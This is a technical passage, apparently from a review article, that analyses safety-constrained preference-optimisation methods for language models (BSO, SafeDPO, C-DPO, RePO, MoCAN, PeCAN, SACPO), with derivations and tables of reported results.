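−log σ( gap + C(h_w − h_l) )

### How the generator weights a pair

The generator affects how strongly a pair pulls on the model. For a pair with model ratio R, the weight is

W(R) = R²φ″(R) + φ″(1/R)/R

Reversing the label changes R to 1/R, so the formula gives W(1/R) = W(R)/R. If a share p of the copies favours one answer, the two pulls balance when p × W(R) = (1 − p) × W(1/R), which simplifies to R = (1 − p)/p. The generator does not appear in this result, so it affects how fast the model approaches the balance point but not where that point is, provided that labels in both directions are present.

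A pair of safe answers starts training at R = 1, since the model is still identical to the reference model. A mixed pair with a safe winner starts at R = e^C. The table shows the weights for penalties of 5 and 30, of which 30 worked best in the paper's tests.

| Generator | Two safe answers | Mixed pair, C = 5 | Mixed pair, C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| KLIEP | 2 | 149 | 1 × 10¹³ |
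| LSIF | 4 | 44,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| SBA, amplification 0.2 | 0.5 | 101 | 1 × 10¹⁵ |

KLIEP and LSIF are older methods for estimating probability ratios. SBA, the scaled Basu's power divergence, comes from Kim, Bae and colleagues. Its weight is (R^(1+a) + R^(−a))/4, where a is an amplification setting.

Nguyen and colleagues want a generator that treats pairs of safe answers much as DPO does but gives extra weight to mixed pairs. They reject the logistic generator because its weight cannot exceed 1, and choose SBA because its weight at R = 1 is 0.5 at any amplification.

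Dividing by 4 makes SBA match DPO at R = 1. Kim, Bae and colleagues chose 4 because every pair starts at R = 1 in ordinary preference training. BSO's penalty moves mixed pairs away from R = 1, by a factor of ten trillion when C is 30, so the scaling no longer keeps their weights moderate.

In SBA's original setting, Kim, Bae and colleagues used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue data. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's winning answers 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO, and the answers were also more varied. Since both losses have the same ideal solution, the difference must come from training that stops short of it. But neither loss included a safety penalty, so the result is no evidence for weights as large as BSO's.

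### The finite optimum depends on unswapped labels

With the original labels, the logistic version of BSO gives the result that Proposition 1 requires for a finite penalty. Let g be the log-ratio gap in favour of the unsafe answer in the two-answer example. The loss is −log σ(g + C) for the 73% of labels that favour the unsafe answer and −log σ(−g − C) for the other 27%. The average loss is lowest when σ(g + C) = 0.73, so g = 1 − C. A penalty of C = 3 therefore gives a gap of −2 and 12% unsafe answers.

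SafeDPO's swap makes the data ratio zero, which no finite gap can match, whether C is 3 or 5. The penalty, which set a tolerance of 12% or 2% before the swap, now affects only the path that training takes.

Nguyen and colleagues call their logistic loss "exactly the SafeDPO objective", but only the formula matches. In their theorem, they average it over the original helpfulness labels, whereas SafeDPO averages it over swapped ones, as their appendix correctly shows. Their practical algorithm also applies SafeDPO's rules for swapping and dropping pairs. They say this gives the effect of a large C without putting a large number in the loss, which would make training unstable.

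Kim and colleagues had already tested a loss very close to the one the theorem covers by adding the margin to DPO on the original helpfulness labels. Even a margin of 10 raised the harmless ratio only to 51.6%. Proposition 1 predicts a far larger effect. At their β of 0.1, a penalty of 10 should multiply the odds of an unsafe answer by e⁻¹⁰⁰, which would outweigh any plausible advantage in helpfulness.

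The likely reason is that a real dataset seldom repeats a pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) also notes that when a pair has only one recorded preference, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, however strong the KL penalty is. If that one label favours the unsafe answer, BSO's loss on the original labels approaches its minimum as the model's preference for the unsafe answer grows without limit. A large safety penalty almost removes such a pair from training but does nothing to discourage the unsafe answer. Reaching the exact finite optimum requires either many labels for each pair or a network that generalises across similar pairs as if each had many labels.

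Swapping is therefore a sensible fix, because it makes every mixed pair favour the safe answer, even when the dataset contains only one label for that pair. The drawback is that C no longer sets a tolerance for unsafe answers.

### The guarantee that survives

With the logistic generator and swapped labels, BSO becomes SafeDPO and inherits its guarantee that the ideal policy never gives an unsafe answer.

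The SBA generator, which Nguyen and colleagues use in their experiments, does not keep even that guarantee. Its loss, apart from a constant, is

R^(1+a) / (4(1 + a)) − R^(−a) / (4a)

As the model favours the safe answer more strongly, R approaches zero and the second term drives the loss to minus infinity, whereas the logistic loss never falls below zero. Training could therefore lower the average SBA loss without limit by widening the gap on one mixed pair, even if the model ranked many other pairs wrongly. Minimising this loss therefore no longer identifies a particular policy. The paper does not discuss this problem. It disappears when the data include labels in both directions, because the reversed copies add a loss that grows with the gap and stops it from widening indefinitely.

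SBA also stops DPO from slowing down on pairs it has already learned. The logistic weight falls towards zero as R does, but with an amplification of 0.2, the SBA weight falls only to about 0.38 and then rises again. Once the gap is 10 beyond the penalty, the SBA weight is 1.85 and the logistic weight is 0.00005. Nothing counteracts this increase on a swapped pair. Kim, Bae and colleagues intended SBA to emphasise pairs on which the model is already confident, and found that it spread the log-ratio gaps more widely.

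Every weight is positive, so BSO still guarantees that every mixed pair pushes the model to favour the safe answer over the unsafe one. That is useful, but plain DPO on the same swapped data guarantees it too.

### Results on two small models

Nguyen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They compared BSO with supervised training, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO, and scored one answer per test prompt with the unified Beaver models. BSO had the best combination of helpfulness and harmless ratio on both models, with a larger lead on Qwen. They also used DeepSeek-V4 as a second judge for the Llama answers, and it rated BSO highest on both criteria. SafeDPO came fairly close on safety in that test but was less helpful.

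One run took about 20 minutes on a single H200 chip for Qwen and 45 for Llama, with no reward or cost model to train first. If the result holds for larger models, BSO would offer a better trade-off than SafeDPO with similar compute.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight penalties and six amplification settings for BSO on Qwen, but describe no similar search for the baselines. They also mention no repeat runs, although small models' results can vary noticeably between runs. As in SafeDPO's tests, the training data, the test prompts and the Beaver judges all come from one project. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, which rose under SafeDPO, so BSO could have the same problem despite a high harmless ratio. They acknowledge that stronger safety training may cause over-refusal.

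The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the generator. SafeDPO is the logistic baseline, but the paper does not give SafeDPO's margin. A clean test would train the logistic and SBA losses on the same swapped pairs with the same C.

### When stronger weighting makes the model worse

Nguyen and colleagues first varied C from 5 to 50 on Qwen, with the amplification fixed at 0.2. At low values, the model stayed helpful but became only slightly safer. The best result came at C = 30, where BSO was slightly safer than SafeDPO. At 40 and above, the larger penalty reduced helpfulness without making the answers safer.

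They then fixed C at 30 and varied the amplification from 0 to 1. The best value was 0.2. Results declined gradually at 0.3 and 0.5, and both safety and helpfulness collapsed from 0.6 onward.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret the first sweep as support for their penalised reward, which they say should separate safe from unsafe answers without overwhelming helpfulness. But in the ideal solution, a larger C always lowers the share of unsafe answers and never changes the relative probabilities of safe ones. If β were 1, a penalty of 10 would leave about one unsafe answer in 8,000 in the two-answer example. With swapped labels, C should not affect the ideal solution. The differences between C = 5 and C = 50 must therefore come from how training proceeds. The paper does not report β, so its best C, 30, can't be converted into a tolerance or carried over to another setup.

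To compare the sweeps more directly, the table gives the weight of a mixed pair at the start of training, calculated from the published weight formula.

| Penalty C | Amplification | Starting weight | Result on Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 101 | Helpful, but only slightly safer |
| 30 | 0.2 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | Best balance |
| 30 | 0.5 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | Gradual decline |
| 40 | 0.2 | 2 × 10²⁰ | Less helpful, no safer |
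| 30 | 0.6 | 2 × 10²⁰ | Both scores collapse |
| 50 | 0.2 | 3 × 10²⁵ | Less helpful, no safer |
| 30 | 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | Both scores collapse |

Results turn bad at the same starting weight in both sweeps. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the penalty and the amplification are partly two ways of changing the same quantity. Numerical overflow might also be involved. Nguyen and colleagues cap the overall size of each update, and computing that size requires squaring the gradients. The square of 2 × 10²⁰ exceeds the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, while the square of 9 × 10¹⁸ does not.

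The cap limits the size of each step, but it does not restore the balance between pairs. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 16. If one pair in five were mixed, about 97% of batches would contain at least one mixed pair. In those batches, pairs of two safe answers would at first have almost no influence, because their weight is 0.5 and a mixed pair's is 10¹⁵. They would gain influence only as the gap on mixed pairs approached 30. It is hard to see how such training preserves helpfulness as well as the paper reports, unless the mixed pairs teach the model to give useful safe answers or the code limits the weights in a way the paper does not mention.

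Amplification also concentrates training on the hardest mixed pairs, which are those with the lowest gaps. If one pair's gap is 5 lower than another's, its weight is about 400 times as large with an amplification of 0.2 and about 22,000 times as large with an amplification of 1. Some hard pairs are informative, but others are hard because their safety labels are wrong. If a labeller marked a harmful answer as safe, that pair's gap would stay low during training, so the pair would take a growing share of each update. The logistic generator limits this damage because no pair's weight can exceed 1. Nguyen and colleagues warn that BSO inherits errors in the safety labels, but they did not test how amplification changes the effect of those errors.

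Even with an amplification of 0, the weight grows in proportion to R and starts at nearly 3 trillion when C is 30. The sweep therefore compares only very strong weightings and leaves out the moderate range between the logistic generator and SBA. SafeDPO's helpfulness also fell when its margin reached 50, although its weights stayed below 1. These results suggest that extra pressure on mixed pairs helps up to a point and then displaces what the model learns from other pairs. It is unknown where that point lies for a larger model or for data other than PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

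## C-DPO redraws labels from reward minus weighted cost

SafeDPO and BSO both train on swapped labels, so a developer cannot use either to aim for a chosen level of safety. Liu and colleagues introduced relabelling under a multiplier, λ, in 2024 with C-DPO (constrained DPO). C-DPO scores every answer by reward minus λ times cost, redraws the winners from those scores, and raises or lowers λ according to the trained model's average cost. With perfect data, this gives the same model as Safe RLHF's average-cost constraint, without reinforcement learning. But Liu and colleagues took a shortcut that their proof does not cover, and the model they call optimal probably still gave unsafe answers between a third and a half of the time.

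### One round of relabelling

C-DPO needs a reward model and a cost model before it starts, unlike SafeDPO, which relabels by yes-or-no safety labels. Liu and colleagues used two public models from the BeaverTails project and scored both answers in each of 15,000 preference pairs once. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Give every answer the score r − λc, using the current λ.
2. Redraw the winner of each pair from the two scores.
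3. Train the model on the new labels with ordinary DPO.
4. Sample answers from the trained model and measure their average cost.
5. Raise λ if the average cost is above the limit, and lower it if the average is below.

They set the limit to 0, started λ at 0.5 and ran 15 rounds. In each round they sampled four answers to each of 1,000 training prompts and changed λ by 0.04 times the average cost. For example, an average cost of −5 would lower λ from 0.5 to 0.3. After several rounds λ settled near 0.4. The algorithm returns the model with the highest average reward among those whose measured cost was below the limit, so it may not return the last model.

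Retraining takes most of the compute. Relabelling takes almost none because the rewards and costs of the stored answers never change. The whole procedure ran on a single 40 GB chip, but the settings allow 3,000 steps per DPO run, or about three passes over the data. If every round used all 3,000, the search for λ would take 15 times as much training as plain DPO. Later methods avoid this repeated training by computing λ in advance.

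### The conditions for equivalence

Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed λ, DPO on the redrawn labels has the same optimum as maximising r − λc with the usual KL penalty. The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one answer beating another with probability σ(the difference in their r − λc). It also assumes that the dataset is large enough, and close enough to those probabilities, that a reward model trained on it would recover r − λc.

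In the two-answer example, λ = 1 gives the unsafe answer a score of 1 − 1 = 0 and the safe answer a score of 0 + 1 = 1. Sampled labels therefore favour the safe answer 73% of the time. DPO's loss is lowest at a log-ratio gap of 1 in favour of the safe answer, where 27% of answers are unsafe. The Lagrangian also gives 27% for λ = 1, so the relabelled data reproduce the penalty's effect exactly.

The proof takes the rewards and costs as given, so if the cost model scores an answer wrongly, C-DPO finds the best model for the wrong cost. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO's equivalence to RLHF also depends on an implicit assumption. The search for λ adds another condition, because each round would have to train to the optimum for the current λ.

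### Choosing the higher score every time

To save compute, Liu and colleagues always labelled the answer with the higher r − λc the winner instead of sampling the labels, according to their appendix. The table shows how this affects the ideal solution in the two-answer example.

| Multiplier λ | Unsafe answers with sampled labels | Unsafe answers when the higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 55% | 100% |
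| 0.6 | 45% | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 0% |
| 1.6 | 10% | 0% |

The labels become unanimous, as on SafeDPO's swapped pairs, and there is no longer a finite optimum. No value of λ gives 10% unsafe answers. A search for one would keep crossing λ = 0.5, where the ideal average cost jumps from +1 to −1.

In a real dataset the change is more gradual because different pairs flip at different values of λ. If answer a is both more helpful and more costly than answer b, the pair flips when λ passes

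(r(a) − r(b)) / (c(a) − c(b))

An answer with 2 more points of reward and 10 more points of cost than the other answer in its pair is no longer preferred once λ exceeds 0.2. Raising λ reverses the labels of more pairs, and the average cost falls. So λ now controls how many pairs favour the lower-cost answer, instead of how strongly each pair does. Setting λ to 0.4 brought the average cost close to zero on this dataset, but that value need not equal the multiplier that solves the constrained problem.

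Like SafeDPO, C-DPO is weak on answers that are missing from the data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) traces this weakness to DPO's loss.

The shortcut matters little for pairs with very different scores. With λ = 0.4, a cost difference of 20 points contributes 8 to the score difference, and the higher-scoring answer would win more than 99.9% of sampled labels anyway. The shortcut matters most for close pairs, where an answer that would win only 55% of sampled labels is always labelled the winner.

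Drawing a label at random also saves little compute compared with using the probability p directly in DPO, which means multiplying the loss for the original order by p and the loss for the reversed order by 1 − p. Both losses need the same log-probabilities, so a training step takes about the same compute. With this weighted loss, the optimum stays finite even if the dataset contains each pair only once.

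### Rewards and costs on BeaverTails

Liu and colleagues tested five models on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, with five answers per prompt. The last column adds an estimate of how many answers were unsafe, assuming costs follow a normal distribution.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost ± standard deviation | Unsafe, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 1.78 | 10.63 ± 19.72 | 71% |
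| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 | 75% |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 | 49% |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 | 22% |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 | 13% |

The DPO baseline uses labels redrawn with the same reward model, so it is effectively C-DPO with λ = 0. The three values of λ therefore show a trade-off, with both reward and cost falling as λ rises.

The comparison with Beaver-v1, the model from the first round of Safe RLHF, is less clear. C-DPO with λ = 0.4 has a much higher reward but is far less safe. The model with λ = 1 comes closer to Beaver-v1 on cost and still has 2.5 more points of reward. However, Beaver-v1 began as Alpaca-7B, while the C-DPO models began as Llama 2 with supervised training on BeaverTails. Liu and colleagues also used the same reward and cost models to label C-DPO's training data and to grade the results.

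Later experiments have not settled the matter. Kim and colleagues did not include C-DPO among SafeDPO's baselines. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) compares several constrained methods but also omits C-DPO, and the C2-DPO in its tables is a different method.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits C-DPO with "explicit safety guarantees", but Wei and colleagues list it as having no guarantee on the policy it returns. Wei and colleagues are right about the trained model, because the equivalence proof assumes perfect data and the experiment shows only that the measured average was below zero.

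Even that average is uncertain. Its standard error is about 0.17 if all 10,000 test answers are independent and about 0.37 if the five answers to each prompt are identical, so the result of −0.58 is between 1.6 and 3.5 standard errors below the limit. Choosing the highest-reward model among those that passed also favours models that passed by luck. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), addresses this kind of uncertainty.

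### Unsafe answers behind an average of −0.58

Liu and colleagues correctly call λ = 0.4 optimal for a limit of 0 on the average cost. The average is 0.58 below zero with a standard deviation of 16.70, so if costs were normally distributed, 49% of the answers would still have a positive cost.

The estimate is rough because costs are unlikely to follow a bell curve. Training pushes the cost model's scores below zero for safe answers and above zero for unsafe ones, which tends to produce two groups. If safe answers average −12 and unsafe ones +20, an overall average of −0.58 means that 36% are unsafe. If the group averages are −20 and +12, 61% are unsafe. With a spread of about 6 points within each group, both cases match the reported average and standard deviation.

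Results from Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, suggest a figure near the lower end. They scored models with version 1.0 of the Beaver judges and reported both the average cost and the share of safe answers. One Llama model had an average cost of 4.12 and gave 46% unsafe answers, and another had an average cost of −6.92 and gave 23%. A straight line between those two points gives about 36% at an average cost of −0.58. Their results also provide a check on the normal approximation, which gives 13% unsafe answers for Beaver-v1, compared with the 9.4% they measured on different prompts.

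The C-DPO paper's sample answers include such a failure. When a prompt asked for the steps to smuggle illegal goods across a border, the model with λ = 0.4 gave them, while the model with λ = 1 explained licences and customs clearance instead.

### Safety compensation

Peng and colleagues use the term "safety compensation" for this effect, in which very safe answers offset unsafe ones. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5, so the average cost of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero.

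Compensation also affects training, because once the average cost falls below the limit, dual updates lower λ and training shifts towards reward, no matter how many individual answers are still unsafe. Peng and colleagues showed this with a model whose average cost was already below zero but which still gave unsafe answers almost half the time. Further training with Safe RLHF's average-cost constraint did not make it safer.

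Compensation in C-DPO can change labels even for harmless requests. Suppose a useful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −5, while a blunt refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −15. Both are safe, so SafeDPO would keep the helpfulness label. With λ = 0.4, C-DPO scores the useful answer at 5 and the refusal at 6, so it ranks the refusal higher. Because C-DPO rewards the model for being safer than necessary, a very safe answer to one prompt can offset an unsafe answer to another.

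A developer can reduce compensation by setting a lower limit. A limit of −9 would have ruled out λ = 0.4 in the C-DPO experiment and allowed λ = 1. But the right limit depends on how the costs are distributed, and a lower one also gives more credit to needless caution. More directly, the developer can use the yes-or-no safety label as the cost. The average cost is then the share of unsafe answers, and no safe answer can offset an unsafe one. The drawback, as with SafeDPO, is that the label does not measure severity.

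### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues keep the cost scores but set every negative cost to zero. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀) − k × average of max(c, 0)

where k is a penalty weight. In the example with costs of −10 and +5, the average of max(c, 0) is 2.5, so the violation remains visible. The average can reach zero only if the model never gives an unsafe answer, which is the hard constraint. Peng and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent if k can grow without bound.

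RePO's k is not a Lagrange multiplier in the usual sense. The standard argument for strong duality requires a model that stays strictly below the limit, and no model can have an average of max(c, 0) below zero. RePO therefore never lowers k, but adds a multiple of the measured violation after each batch until k reaches a fixed cap. Because of this cap, RePO may not fully enforce the hard constraint. In the two-answer example with β = 1, the share of unsafe answers is σ(1 − k), so a cap of 3.2 would leave 10% unsafe.

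RePO is a reinforcement learning method and needs the same kinds of models as Safe RLHF. In each batch, it separates the new answers by cost. Safe answers contribute only to the reward objective, while unsafe ones contribute to a mixture of reward and cost, with more weight on cost as k grows.

In the clearest test, Peng and colleagues trained models with Safe RLHF and RePO on the same prompts, repeating the runs with five seeds. In the last steps, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, while only a few were unsafe under RePO. They also compared finished models, using the PKU-SafeRLHF test set for the Beaver columns and mostly other prompts for the GPT-4 judgments.

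| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (Beaver) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
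| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO had the highest share of safe answers in all four comparisons without lowering the average reward. But it also had the lowest average cost, so some of the gain may come from stronger safety training in general, which makes these results weaker evidence about compensation. On Llama, RePO had an average cost of −12.43 and 8.5% unsafe answers, close to Safe RLHF's −12.50 and 9.4% on Alpaca. The Beaver models that scored the answers also supplied RePO's training signal, and GPT-4 still judged 28% of RePO's answers on Alpaca unsafe.

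Another approach constrains the distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires the trained model to be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. This rules out trades that make a few answers much worse. But if the reference model is unsafe half the time, a model that is unsafe almost as often could still meet the constraint.

Limiting the worst cases may also greatly reduce reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, where policies could meet an average-cost limit and still have a few episodes with very high cost. In navigation tasks with many hazards, tightening the constraint made reward collapse before the worst episodes came within the budget. Language models may have an easier task, since a safe and useful reply often exists, but the result is a reason not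 to assume that a stricter limit will always work.

### Labels from the model's own safety judgement

C-DPO uses two separate scorers that stay fixed during training. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking*, instead take safety scores from the model they are training. They feed it safe and unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and record its internal activity at the end of each answer. For each layer, they train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart, and a weighted combination of the classifiers gives the score.

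The model then writes several answers to each safety-related prompt, and the scorer orders them into preference pairs. During DPO training, the scorer also sets how confident each label should be:

p = σ(α × (score of winner − score of loser))

The loss gives the original order weight p and the reversed order weight 1 − p. (One line of the paper swaps the two weights, but its gradient calculation uses them this way.) If p is 0.8, the loss for that pair is lowest at a log-ratio gap of 1.39, whereas C-DPO's unanimous labels leave no finite optimum. However, the score covers only safety, and there is no multiplier or other term to balance safety against helpfulness.

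Deng and colleagues measured the share of unsafe answers on three sets of prompts, using Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge as independent judges. The table averages the six results for each model. "Fresh sampling" means DPO with new answers in every pass and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model.

| Model | Supervised training | DPO | Re-ranking | Fresh sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 17.1% |
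| Llama-2-13B | 25.0% | 25.7% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 4.8% |

The Qwen figures for supervised training and re-ranking are recalculated here because the paper's averages of 22.4% and 5.9% do not match its individual results. Re-ranking took about 2.1 times as much compute as supervised training, compared with 688 times for fresh sampling on the 7-billion-parameter models. Re-ranking clearly improved the two smaller models but barely improved Llama-2-13B.

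Using the model being trained as the scorer removes the need for a large reward model. But training changes the internal activity that the classifiers take as input, so Deng and colleagues update the classifiers on every batch. The scorer itself chooses which answer ranks higher in each pair in those batches, so if it consistently mistakes one kind of harmful answer for a safe one, the updates will tend to reinforce the mistake. C-DPO's fixed cost model can make the same error, but training does not make it worse.

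The method also depends on how safe the model is at the start. Deng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to be toxic and then applied re-ranking, which reduced the share of unsafe answers only from 48.2% to 44.1%. They found that most of the model's most likely answers received negative scores, so there were few safe answers to rank first. Supervised training on safe answers before re-ranking worked much better.

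*SPA* (2025) has the model revise its answers as well as score them, which could supply safe answers that the first attempts lacked. It then orders the pairs lexicographically, so helpfulness counts only after the safety requirement, much as in SafeDPO. It also drops inconsistent judgements and gives more weight to pairs with a large, confident difference. These filters can remove noisy labels, but they cannot catch a mistake the model makes confidently every time.

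## MoCAN, PeCAN and SACPO fix the multiplier before training

C-DPO has to train a new model to find out whether its multiplier was too low. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that, in theory, scored answers from the reference model are enough to work out how safe the ideal model would be at any multiplier λ. A developer can therefore find the right multiplier first and then train the language model once. The paper's two methods, MoCAN and PeCAN, are built on this result. SACPO also trains with a fixed multiplier but leaves the developer to choose it. None of the three methods corrects λ if the trained model turns out less safe than the theory predicts.

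### The explicit dual function

For a fixed λ, the closed-form solution gives the best model. Putting that model back into the Lagrangian leaves a short formula for the dual function:

g(λ) = λ × limit + β × average over prompts of ln Z(λ)

Z(λ) = average over the reference model's answers of exp((r − λc)/β)

DPO cancels the rescaling number Z because nobody can sum over every possible answer to compute it. But Z is an average over the reference model's answers, so a developer can estimate it by sampling and scoring some of them.

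In the two-answer example, with a limit of −0.8, the formula becomes

g(λ) = −0.8λ + ln(½e^(1−λ) + ½e^λ)

This falls from 0.62 at λ = 0 to −0.27 at λ = 1.6, then rises to −0.09 at λ = 3. Its lowest value equals the score of the best permitted model, which has an average reward of 0.10 and a KL penalty of 0.37.

Huang and colleagues prove that g is convex and smooth, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The curvature of g is the variance of the cost among the ideal model's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. As long as answers to the same prompt differ in cost, there is only one best multiplier, and near it each step shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor. The proof also requires that some model can meet the limit with some margin. It has a small error in its bound on the curvature, which it gives as G/β, where G is the largest possible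 size of the safety score. The variance can be as large as G², so the safe step size may be smaller than the paper's bound implies.

### Estimating the multiplier from samples

The search for λ works as follows:

1. Sample many answers to each prompt from the reference model, and score each one for reward and cost.
2. For a trial value of λ, give each answer a weight of exp((r − λc)/β), and rescale the weights for each prompt so that they add up to 1.
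3. Average the costs using these weights. The result estimates the ideal model's average cost at that λ.
4. Raise λ if this estimate is above the limit, lower it if the estimate is below, and repeat from step 2. λ may not go below zero.

Only the first step uses the language model. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. That is about twice as many as C-DPO generates over 15 rounds, but they all come from one model, and the developer can reuse their scores for other limits and values of β. Huang and colleagues also point out that C-DPO's update formula lets λ become negative, which would reward harm. This made no difference in C-DPO's experiment, where λ settled near 0.4.

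The estimate is biased when there are few answers per prompt. Huang and colleagues found that with fewer than about 100 answers, the search returned multipliers that were too high, especially for strict limits. If the reference model answers a prompt safely 1% of the time, 128 samples have a 28% chance of containing no safe answer. No multiplier can then make the estimated model safe on that prompt, so the search raises λ to compensate on other prompts, an error that favours safety.

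A small β makes the problem worse. At the β of 0.1 used for MoCAN, a one-point lead in r − λc multiplies an answer's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The estimate for each prompt therefore depends almost entirely on the best-scoring of the 128 answers, but the true ideal model could give high probability to better answers that the sample missed.

### MoCAN and PeCAN

MoCAN takes its rewards and costs from existing models. Once it has found λ, it scores both answers in each preference pair by r − λc. It then draws the winner at random, and each answer wins with probability σ(its score − the other's score). Finally, it runs ordinary DPO on the new labels. In the two-answer example with λ = 1.6, the unsafe answer scores −0.6 and the safe answer 1.6, so the safe answer wins 90% of the draws and the ideal model gives the unsafe answer 10% of the time, as required.

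C-DPO's proof assumes the same random draw, but its experiments did not use it. MoCAN draws only one label per pair, so the two procedures still agree on most pairs whose scores are very different.

PeCAN is for developers who have preference labels but no reward or cost model. It first trains two models with DPO, one on helpfulness labels (π_H) and one on labels for the safer answer (π_S). By DPO's own formula, β times the log-ratio between a trained model and the reference model equals the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. PeCAN therefore scores an answer by

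β ln(π_H(y)/π₀(y)) + λ × β ln(π_S(y)/π₀(y))

It uses these scores both to find λ and to draw labels for a third DPO run, which trains the final model.

The unknown constants cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared, but not in a fixed limit on cost. Huang and colleagues therefore require the trained model to be safer than the reference model by a chosen amount on average. With PeCAN, a developer can require an improvement of 3 points but not an average cost below zero, because preference labels alone do not determine where zero is.

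PeCAN also inherits any error in its first two models. Huang and colleagues compared both kinds of score with human labels and found that the Beaver models' probabilities were better calibrated than the DPO models'. They cite this as one reason PeCAN performed slightly worse than MoCAN in their tests.

### SACPO's two stages

SACPO needs neither reward and cost models nor a dual function. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, start from the closed-form solution for reward minus weighted cost. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the solution splits into two steps:

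π(y) ∝ π_H(y) × exp(−λc(y)/β)

Here π_H is the ideal model for helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, use the result as the new reference model, and then train on safety labels with β/λ in place of β. In the two-answer example, 73% of answers are unsafe after the first stage, which is odds of 2.72 to 1. With λ = 1.6, the second stage multiplies those odds by e^(−3.2), which reduces the unsafe share to 10%.

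The two stages can use different prompts and different training methods. Wachi and colleagues tried DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. A developer can also start from a published model that is already helpful and run only the safety stage.

The second stage relies on disagreement among the safety labels. In the example, labellers who judge by cost pick the safe answer 88% of the time, so DPO has a finite optimum that depends on λ. If they always picked it, DPO would have no finite optimum, as on SafeDPO's swapped pairs, and λ could not set the share of unsafe answers.

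Wachi and colleagues avoided updating λ during training because measurements of a language model's safety are noisy and repeated training is slow. Instead, they trained models with a range of β/λ values and compared them. P-SACPO needs only one safety-trained model. It trains that model with a λ that is deliberately too high, then averages its weights with the helpful model's, giving the safer model a share q.

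A calculation that is not in the paper suggests why this might work. Averaging the log-probabilities of the two ideal models, with a share q for the safer one, gives exactly the ideal model for a multiplier of q × λ. In the two-answer example, a mixture that gives a share of 0.53 to a model trained with λ = 3 would act like a model trained with λ = 1.6. Averaging the weights of two neural networks only approximates averaging their log-probabilities, so a developer still has to test each mixture, though making one requires no further training.

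### What an error in the multiplier does

The right multiplier in the two-answer example is about 1.6 when β is 1 and about 0.61 when β is 0.1. The table shows the share of unsafe answers when the multiplier is slightly wrong.

| Multiplier | Unsafe answers, β = 1 | Unsafe answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 17% | 56% |
| Correct | 10% | 10% |
| 20% too high | 5.5% | 1% |

An error of δ in the multiplier changes the odds of an unsafe answer by a factor of exp(2δ/β), so the same error does far more harm when β is small. The jump would be more gradual in a real dataset because different prompts cross from unsafe to safe at different values of λ. Still, both papers used β = 0.1 for most of their models.

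Explicit dual optimisation would raise λ in response to unsafe-answer rates of 17% or 56%. A method that fixes λ in advance has no such step, although a developer can still test the finished model and train again.

### What the two bounds cover

Huang and colleagues bound the damage from inaccurate reward and cost models. Let ε be the typical error in the cost difference between two answers from the reference model. Then the ideal model for the learned scores misses the required safety improvement by at most

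ε × (0.71 + 0.71 × √M)

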